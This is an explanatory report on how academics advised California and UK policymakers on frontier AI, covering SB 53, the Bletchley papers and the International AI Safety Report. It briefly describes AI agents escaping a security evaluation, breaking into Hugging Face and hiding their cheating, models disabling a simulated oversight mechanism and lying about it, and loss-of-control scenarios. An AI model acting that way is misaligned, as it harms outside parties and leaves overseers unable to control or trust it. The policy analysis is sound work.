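Newsom's three advisers were Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Chayes, a mathematician and computer scientist, was dean of the college of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. With 20 colleagues, they wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). Everyone on the team came from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie and took part as an individual rather than on behalf of an employer.

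The most prominent academic opponent of SB 1047 led the team, which included none of the four professors who had written in support of the bill. Two of those four, Bengio and Lessig, were among the 24 outside reviewers of the draft. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton sceptic, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who has co-founded several technology companies, also reviewed it.

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. The AI Alliance, an industry and university group founded by IBM and Meta, posted its answers in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The final version, published on 17 June, summarised the comments and added newer evidence. For example, Anthropic had put extra safeguards on a model in May because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Most of the new evidence came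 from AI companies' own reports.

Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify": the state should draw on developers' expertise, since they know most about their models, but should also have independent ways to check what they say. The group cited tobacco companies' suppression of research on the harm their products did. It also noted that an oil industry task force heard a Stanford engineer warn that climate change could halt economic growth, and that some of the industry's leaders were still dismissing such projections long afterward. The group was careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

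It also included current figures from a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average scores were 47% for risks, 31% for the steps they took to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

The group recommended that developers publish more about their data, safety and security practices, testing and effects. It wanted outsiders to evaluate models, with legal protection ("safe harbour") for those who do so in good faith. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers and creating a system for reporting harm, and advised the state to revise the thresholds for these rules as the technology changed. It took no position on any particular bill.

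### From the report to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to require disclosure from the largest developers, using the working group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* names the group in its opening findings and repeats one of its eight principles almost word for word.

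| Subject | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish more on data, safety, security, testing and later effects | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risks; nothing on data or later effects | Publish a safety protocol and the auditor's report |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Developers disclose how far outsiders were involved, but need not involve any; no protection for evaluators | A compulsory yearly audit |
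| Whistleblowers | Clear protection | New protection only for employees whose job covers critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers |
| Incident reports | A system for reporting harm after release | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most types must involve actual harm | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm |
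| Thresholds | Adaptable, with clear aims | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for most duties; yearly recommendations for changes | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost; yearly updates by regulation |

The law drew most on the group's recommendations about transparency. It also followed the group's advice to look at how companies use models internally before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, every three months by default.

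The law left out compulsory outside testing, which was the "verify" half of the group's slogan and the half that would have cost companies the most. A company can meet this part of the law by explaining its approach to using third parties and stating that none took part.

Late amendments also narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections by reducing the number of people who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report that an employer has broken the rules, but SB 53 does not protect that engineer for reporting dangerous conduct that the rules allow. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The late changes also cut the maximum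 fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The professors probably deserve less credit for SB 53 than the Assembly's analysts implied when they wrote that it sought to put the group's recommendations into effect. SB 1047 already included published safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports before the group existed. It also included CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give researchers cheaper access to computing power; under SB 53, the University of California would host it if possible. The group's main contribution may have been political, since its report let Newsom sign the milder parts of a bill he had vetoed and say that experts had recommended them. Even he said the new law "does a little, not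 enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law, saying that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that this was "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

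The case points to a weakness in the law. Companies write the rules that bind them, and a detailed, demanding framework gives the Attorney General more to enforce than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less. The law does make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, because developers must publish and justify any major change to their framework.

A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Pho reported that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth was the closest fit, because the agents tried to hide that they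 had cheated on the evaluation. It covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours, because the bill counted a model acting on its own as an incident if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Reporting the break-in would not have prevented it, and an auditor might also have missed the problem. SB 53 also missed similar break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, and an earlier one in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Wiener told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that Newsom should have signed the original bill. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

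Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed. The company wanted a requirement to monitor the most capable models for serious incidents during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*, adds that OpenAI now favours "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that can later become a national standard. A large company can accept this more easily than fifty different laws.

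The incidents also count against Ng's proposal to regulate only the uses of AI. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, before any customer had used the model, so a law that regulated only uses would not have covered it.

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, and Cuéllar, a co-author, also co-wrote the working group's report. They now say that California needs better outside evaluation and must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. As *Trust but Verify* discloses, Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates.

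### How much evidence should a law require?

The arguments about both bills rested on a dispute over how much evidence governments need before they regulate, a form of the evidence dilemma. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Li and Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They proposed that researchers first list the risks and study the marginal risk of each, meaning how much AI adds to the danger from existing tools such as search engines. Researchers would then list the possible policies and work out which suit which circumstances. Seven of the 17 authors later wrote or reviewed the California report.

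Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring too much evidence before regulating can stop that evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against the companies in court. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart.

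Their solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and his co-authors accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, since the rule produces the missing evidence and at worst a few companies do some unnecessary paperwork.

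To illustrate how calls for more evidence can serve an industry, they print part of the Lofgren letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and invite readers to guess which is which. The comparison is clever but proves little, because the same argument can be more wrong in one case than in another. Scientists already had strong evidence in 1965 that smoking caused cancer, while in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause mass casualties.

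The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard of evidence for policies that commit governments heavily. They also called for incident reporting and work on transparency requirements, though Casper's group found these proposals vague. SB 1047 was hard to classify because it combined process rules on audits and incident reports with a substantive ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A legislator who accepted both papers could have passed the process rules and postponed the ban.

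SB 53 is roughly that compromise. It bans no models, and its most substantive requirement is that companies keep their own promises, so it should easily satisfy Bommasani's test. The working group, for which Bommasani was a lead writer, had already moved some way towards Casper's position. It kept the idea of marginal risk but counted modelling and scientific reasoning as evidence, noting that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. It also recommended policies designed to generate evidence.

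Casper's paper lists 15 kinds of process rule that would help governments learn about AI risks. SB 53 clearly includes four of them: basic information about models, internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, and descriptions of security measures. It partly covers four more, on outside assessment, access to documents, whistleblowers and incident reports, and leaves out the other seven. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring audits and shutdown plans, and by letting courts compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its rivals.

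The Hugging Face case supports Casper's argument. The rule was meant to collect evidence, but the legislature set a high bar for that evidence by requiring harm before most incidents count. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it, and a less forthcoming company could have kept quiet without breaking the rule.

Bommasani's caution looks more justified on thresholds. Within months of the veto, developers were making large gains by giving models more computing power while they answer questions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a strong model could be much cheaper to train than expected. A strict law tied to the computing power used in training might have covered the wrong models, although SB 1047 let the state update its threshold every year. A badly chosen threshold does less damage in a process rule, because a company covered by mistake mostly faces extra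 paperwork.

Process rules produce useful evidence only if someone outside the company can check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, complains that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of them, but the details will be anonymised and combined. University researchers who want to study a particular failure will therefore still depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

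## What did university scientists advise the UK government?

From 2023 the British government hired some academics to test AI models, while others advised on the papers that ministers took to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Most wanted more safety research and outside testing of frontier AI. They disagreed about the risk of losing control of AI, and a House of Lords committee later concluded that ministers had worried too much about it.

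### The Frontier AI Taskforce

In spring 2023 the government set up a taskforce with £100 million to build Britain's abilities in foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main job was to assess the risks. In the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) progress report, its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous abilities, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

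When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth recruited from DeepMind, Microsoft, safety non-profits and universities. Yarin Gal, an associate professor who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the summit, in what Computer Weekly called a consultative role.

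The taskforce became a permanent AI Safety Institute at the summit. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months, and that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, was joining to lead research on AI's effects on society. Two of the institute's three research directors were now Oxford academics, and the third, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind.

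Gal's team could run its own tests because the leading companies had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, whereas outside advisers usually have to rely on results that someone else chooses to share. In return, the team's researchers gave up some independence from the government. They worked inside a ministry, under its rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving, and ministers answered to Parliament for the researchers' work.

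The taskforce's advisory board began with seven members. The only AI researchers were Yoshua Bengio, who worked at a university, and Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI. Three members were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were a leading family doctor and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit. The board could advise on how AI might help someone build a weapon, but it was less well placed to question whether loss of control deserved so much attention, because both AI researchers already took that danger seriously.

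### The papers for Bletchley

The government published three papers on frontier AI shortly before the summit of 1–2 November 2023. The science department wrote the main one, and a second drew on intelligence assessments. The third, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser.

Officials wrote the Government Office for Science paper after consulting more than 50 experts. They thanked 50 people by name, about half of them from universities, including Geoffrey Hinton and the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor. Seven of the 50 worked at Google DeepMind, and three held both a university post and a company job, among them Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic.

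The officials warned that many experts who expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) to arrive soon stood to gain commercially from it, while independent experts generally could not see inside the models. The experts they consulted gave dates for its first appearance ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never happen. Several experts at the leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years.

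On the most extreme danger, the officials found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, though many experts thought this highly unlikely. An AI system would first need some control over something important, such as weapons or finance. It would then have to use that control while defeating people's attempts to stop it. The paper describes three ways this could come about:

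- A system that can improve itself pursues its goal in a harmful way and avoids correction or shutdown.
- One company gets so far ahead that its model controls many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- People hand more and more critical systems to AI until they can no longer do without it, even though they don't fully understand it.

Even someone who finds the first route far-fetched might worry about the last, because it does not require a machine that resists its makers. The experts also disagreed about whether engineers could build a reliable off switch.

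The UK science department's main paper, *Frontier AI*, had a review panel of eight, including Bengio, the Princeton sceptic Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York. The panel only commented on the draft, and the department made clear that the paper did not represent the reviewers' views.

The department's officials distinguished two kinds of loss of control. People might hand over decisions to AI and find them hard to take back, or AI systems might actively seek influence. The second would require AI systems that tend to reduce human control and can do so despite countermeasures. Officials saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as manipulating people and hacking, but judged that these did not yet pose a significant risk. They called the catastrophic version "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

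In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI and accompanying GO Science discussion*, Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the safety start-up Aligned AI, complained of a "bold claim" that AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. The department's wording was much more cautious.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* also describes five scenarios for 2030, ranging from one in which evaluators can't be sure a powerful AI is behaving honestly to one in which AI disappoints investors. The scenarios are a poor guide to what is likely, because officials deliberately left out any largely benign future. The report also acknowledges that experts developed and reviewed them quickly, in time for the summit, and might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

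### Academics at the summit

The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 46 universities, academies, think tanks and campaign groups, slightly more than it has companies and industry bodies. The 46 include Oxford, Stanford, Berkeley, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the eight roundtables that took up much of the summit's first day. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on unpredictable advances. His group noted that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, even if it proves dangerous. Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute chaired the one on AI's effects on society, where participants argued that frontier AI already threatened democracy and human rights.

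Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the session on what scientists should do. Participants wanted new kinds of model designed to be safe from the start, with off switches that nobody can remove. They thought companies should have to show that their products are safe, and scientists should design the tests.

Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Her group agreed that current models posed no existential risk and repeated, almost word for word, the Government Office for Science's sentence about insufficient evidence to rule one out. Officials had drawn that view from interviews with experts, and within a week it was part of the summit's record. The group went further than the officials on policy, suggesting that governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development.

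Academics disagreed in public about whether the summit had its priorities right. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Stuart Russell argued beforehand that building something cleverer than people could lead to extinction, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute was among the experts who disagreed. Comments collected by the University of Oxford (2023) were also split. One academic objected that governments were using frontier AI as an excuse not to regulate harms they already understood. Robert Trager, who directs an Oxford programme on AI governance, praised the new safety institutes and the choice of Bengio to lead an international scientific report.

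Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, but it gave the institute's researchers access to models before release, which academics outside government rarely get.

### The House of Lords inquiry

While the government was preparing for Bletchley, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was holding its own inquiry into large language models. It heard from 41 expert witnesses, and Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, served as its specialist adviser. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, came out on 2 February 2024.

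The academic witnesses didn't agree about catastrophic risk. Russell told the committee that adding safety to an AI system after building it "just does not work", and that developers would have to change the basic design. He pointed out that nuclear operators have to show how likely a sudden disaster is, and that AI developers could not do so. McDermid said that aviation engineers design software so that they can find a fault quickly. He did not think anyone could yet analyse language models that way, and wanted this to be a research priority.

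Others rated the danger lower. Another professor told the committee, according to a UK Parliament transcript, "I do not see a strong existential risk from large language models". The professor considered nuclear proliferation and climate change more pressing. Jean Innes, who ran the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, warned about mass disinformation. Neil Lawrence, who holds the DeepMind chair at Cambridge, saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", meaning that companies might shape the rules to suit themselves.

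The committee judged that a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, was unlikely within three years but not impossible. It called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted the government to focus more on commercial opportunities and on immediate harms such as fraud, cyberattacks and AI-made images of child abuse.

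The committee and Russell differ partly because they addressed different questions. The committee looked three years ahead at one kind of AI, whereas Russell's warnings concern machines more capable than people, whenever they arrive. An expert could agree with both. But a three-year forecast can't show that longer-term fears are exaggerated, and McLean admitted in evidence to the committee that there were no agreed warning signs for a catastrophe.

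The three-year period ends in early 2027. The committee thought that AI agents able to hack their way around the internet did not yet exist, but it did not rule out a sudden leap in ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was far smaller than what the committee counted as a catastrophe, but it suggests that the members were right to be more cautious about future abilities than their statements on existential risk imply.

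The committee wanted tougher regulation than the government did. It called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk models and said that relying on promises from a few firms would be naïve. It also examined Hogarth's investments in AI companies, which he had agreed to sell where they conflicted with his new job. The committee found no sign that the investments had influenced policy, but thought the government had told the public too little. It wanted anyone in such a post to confirm publicly within six months that they had dealt with any conflicts of interest.

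### From safety to security

The institute kept its professors after Labour won the general election in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The same day, the UK government (2025) announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic about using AI to help the economy grow.

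Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. According to UKAuthority, he said the institute's work "won't change" but also promised a renewed focus.

Critics gave more weight to the promised new focus than to the reassurance. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025) treated the change as a retreat from the institute's founding purpose, which included work on loss of control. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* predicted an end to work on bias and free speech, and linked the decision to Britain's refusal in Paris that week to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory because it thought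 frontier AI was too vulnerable to attack for national security use.

Kyle had a point about weapons and hacking, which Hogarth had listed a year earlier among the institute's first subjects for testing. Hogarth's list had also included AI's effects on individuals and society, the area he gave to Summerfield. These social questions were more vulnerable because Kyle's explanation of the name left most of them out.

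Concern about loss of control persisted in government. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke of future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. The House of Lords Library later quoted him in a briefing that described the likelihood and impact of such a loss of control as uncertain. The Library's researchers were therefore more open to the possibility than the Lords committee had been in 2024.

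### Working with the institute in 2026

Academics can join the institute's staff, as Gal and Summerfield did, or work on its questions from their own universities with a grant.

The main source of such grants is the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. It funds research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under control. Critics of the new name had feared that this part of the old safety agenda would suffer. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and some also receive computing power, which few universities can afford on the scale AI companies use. In February 2026 the institute announced the first grants, to about 60 projects.

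Scientists who take a grant keep their university posts, so they give up less independence from ministers than they would in a government job. Their independence from companies is harder to judge. The project's funders include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined them in 2026, so companies that build frontier models are helping to pay for academic research on how to control them.

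## How is the International AI Safety Report written?

Yoshua Bengio has the final say on every word of the International AI Safety Report, although the British government commissions it and employs most of the staff who run it. The 29 countries that nominate advisers can comment on drafts but can't block them. This gives Bengio more control than academics usually get on American or British government committees.

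### Who appoints whom

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed they needed a shared scientific account of the risks of frontier AI. Britain, as host, asked Bengio to produce it. Three months later, the UK government published the rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give Bengio, as chair, final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

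The UK government said it had drawn on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for the report. Governments approve or reject that panel's summary for policymakers line by line, but they can't do this with the International AI Safety Report. This lets Bengio's team work faster and write more bluntly, but it also gives Bengio a great deal of influence.

An edition goes through roughly these steps:

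1. Bengio settles the scope and picks the writers, with advice from a secretariat.
2. The writers summarise published research. They may cite work that no journal has reviewed, because the field moves so quickly.
3. Outside specialists check early drafts.
4. An Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations comment on a combined draft.
5. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. If panel members can't agree, Bengio decides.
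6. The panel sees a near-final version, and members who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

Thirty-three people wrote the 2026 edition, led by Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national computer science institute. Eighteen listed a university or research institute as their affiliation. Most of the others came from think tanks and non-profits, several of which work on AI safety, and nobody came from a company that builds frontier models.

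Bengio included people who do not share his worries. The team had Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had argued in print over how much evidence a law requires, and Sayash Kapoor, who has written sceptically about AI with his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan was one of the 24 senior advisers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Eighteen companies and about 30 civil society organisations reviewed the draft. Five of those organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had someone on the writing team, so the review was not entirely external.

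The advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some are academics and some work for their governments. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Brazil nominated a professor at the University of São Paulo, and Canada nominated its chief science adviser. The United States, which had backed the 2025 edition, commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to support the final version.

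The secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, which supplied nine of its 14 named staff in 2026. The other five came from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) claims that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content. It would be more accurate to say that no company or government could force a change, because the same page explains that the writers adopted reviewers' comments where they thought it necessary, and the secretariat advises Bengio on whom to appoint.

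### Five publications in two years

| Edition | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024, for the Seoul summit | The first attempt at a shared assessment |
| First full report | January 2025, for the Paris summit | Wide scope, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |
| First key update | October 2025 | Models that reason step by step and work alone for longer |
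| Second key update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026, for the Delhi summit | Narrower scope, with new forecasts and scenarios |

In a foreword to Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the British government pointed out how much researchers did not yet know. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), followed eight months later. By that autumn, the writers thought an annual report was too slow. Bengio (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that significant changes could happen within months, or sometimes weeks, so the team would publish shorter updates between editions.

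The findings became more worrying between the two full reports, mainly because researchers had more to observe. At the start of 2025, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person less than ten minutes, and by the end of the year they could do some that take half an hour. Several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models also became better at telling a test from real use, which makes safety test results harder to trust. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

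### What the 2026 writers found, and how sure they were

The International AI Safety Report expresses confidence in ordinary words, such as "strong" or "early" evidence. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. They were much less sure that AI had made attacks more common or more damaging, since better detection could also explain a rise in recorded attacks. They judged that AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, but had probably played a limited part in the theft of data and passwords.

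The International AI Safety Report also stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete real-world attack without human help. That finding was out of date by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The evidence on jobs was mixed. Studies covering the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI, or its use of AI, and overall employment. Several other studies found that employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen since late 2022, while it held steady or grew for their older colleagues. Most of this research measures how many of a job's tasks AI could do, because there is little data on how much people use AI at work.

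Some claims in the International AI Safety Report rest on much less evidence than others. To show that people can lose skills by relying on AI, the report cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of using AI. One study of one skill can't show how common the problem is, and the report describes the evidence on AI and human autonomy as early.

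### How the writers recorded a disagreement

The sharpest disagreement is in the section on loss of control. Some experts think that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible (the report cites six works for this view). Others think such outcomes are implausible, either because AI systems "will never develop the necessary capabilities" or because monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time (four works).

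They then explain what the two sides disagree about. A severe loss of control would require three things:

- **Capability.** The system would have to be able to escape oversight and carry out long plans. The length of task that agents can manage alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but in 2025 agents still failed reliably at longer ones.
- **Propensity.** The system would have to tend to use those abilities against people's wishes. In one experiment, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.
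- **Opportunity.** People would have to give the system enough access, for example to cloud computing or a power grid.

Anyone who thinks one of these three conditions will never be met can reject the whole scenario. The propensity experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the instruction invited the behaviour. Still, the list gave later investigators something concrete to check, and in September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had been present in the Hugging Face break-in.

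The passage does not estimate how many experts hold each view, so a minister who reads it learns that scientists disagree and why, but not whether the field is evenly split or one side is a small minority.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and his co-authors wrote the 2026 edition to help governments with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

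Scientists can't yet predict or explain much of what models do. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a regulator who saw only those scores would have missed the problem.

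The other cause is that companies do not publish everything they know about their models. Removing certain material from the training data can stop a model from learning about biological threats, for example, but outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the work.

Competition between companies and slow legislation make the dilemma worse. A major law usually takes years to pass, while the best models improve from month to month.

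The 2026 edition comes close to Casper's view that governments can start by requiring companies to disclose information. It lists new transparency and incident-reporting rules among the developments that may ease the problem, but says they are too recent to judge.

### Does the report avoid recommending policies?

Under the 2024 rules, the report must be "neutral on policy issues" and recommend no policies. It complies in a literal sense, since it doesn't ask for a licence, a regulator or a treaty. It also describes the drawbacks of measures that many safety researchers favour. For instance, it says that international agreements limit countries' freedom to experiment, and that models trained to refuse questions about hacking may also refuse to help people defending a network.

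Readers can still take the report as advice. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, summarised the 2026 edition as recommending several layers of safeguards and calling for stronger critical infrastructure. The report said only that layers work better than any single safeguard and that strengthening infrastructure is one way to prepare for accidents. The difference is small for a reader who already wants to reduce the risk.

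The choice of topics matters more than the wording. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and Bengio dropped all four in 2026 to concentrate on the risks of frontier AI. The 2026 edition can help a government compare ways of managing those risks, but it gives almost no help in deciding whether regulators should spend their time on frontier models or on biased hiring software. The report is therefore fairly neutral about which policies to adopt for frontier AI, but not about whether frontier AI deserves the attention.

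Tucker and colleagues made the same objection to the UN panel. Bengio answers that the UN panel covers the broader subjects, and that rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest. This division of labour is reasonable as long as governments read the work of both. It also means the International AI Safety Report concentrates on the questions with the least research to summarise.

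Bengio's advocacy complicates his role as chair, because he has asked the US Senate for licensing and signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. At the 2026 launch he told Transformer that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He made clear that he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair, when he argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement, but few readers are likely to keep the two roles apart.

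There is some evidence that his opinions do not dictate the report's contents. In the same interview he worried that companies could use AI to preserve monopolies and that politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power, but the 2026 edition has no section on either.

### Benefits and company data

The International AI Safety Report covers risks in much more depth than benefits. The press release for its second update acknowledged AI's "immense potential benefits" but said the focus was on identifying risks and testing ways to reduce them. That focus follows from the mandate, since governments requested the report at a safety summit. The report does discuss some benefits. The section on jobs, for example, reports productivity gains of 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. But a government that wants to weigh the downsides of a restriction will need other sources.

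The reliance on companies' own data is a more serious problem. The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside sources that AI companies published or that their employees largely wrote. All four sources it cites for the use of AI in hacking by groups linked to states have an asterisk, while the American and Danish studies on employment have none. So the finding on cyberattacks, which the report calls strong, depends much more on companies' own accounts than the finding on jobs, which it calls mixed.

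The writers could hardly have avoided this, because only the companies can see what their users ask for. The asterisks at least show readers where to be sceptical. The report also uses tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In these tests, two models were good at obtaining computing power, one of the steps an AI system would need to copy itself, but less consistent at the other steps. Those results are independent of the companies, but not of the government that commissioned the report.

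### Who uses it, and whether there will be a third

Members of the advisory panel are expected to promote the findings at home, and some governments have done so. The Australian government summarises the 2026 edition on its website and concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt suitable ways of managing risk. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI each wrote a foreword. The British government translated the 2025 summary into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The Singapore Consensus, which was drafted by scientists, used the 2025 edition as a starting point. These examples show that officials and scientists read the report, but not that any government changed a policy because of it. That would be hard to prove because the report doesn't recommend policies.

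Britain pays for the report, partly through a direct contract with Mila, and owns the copyright. It has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

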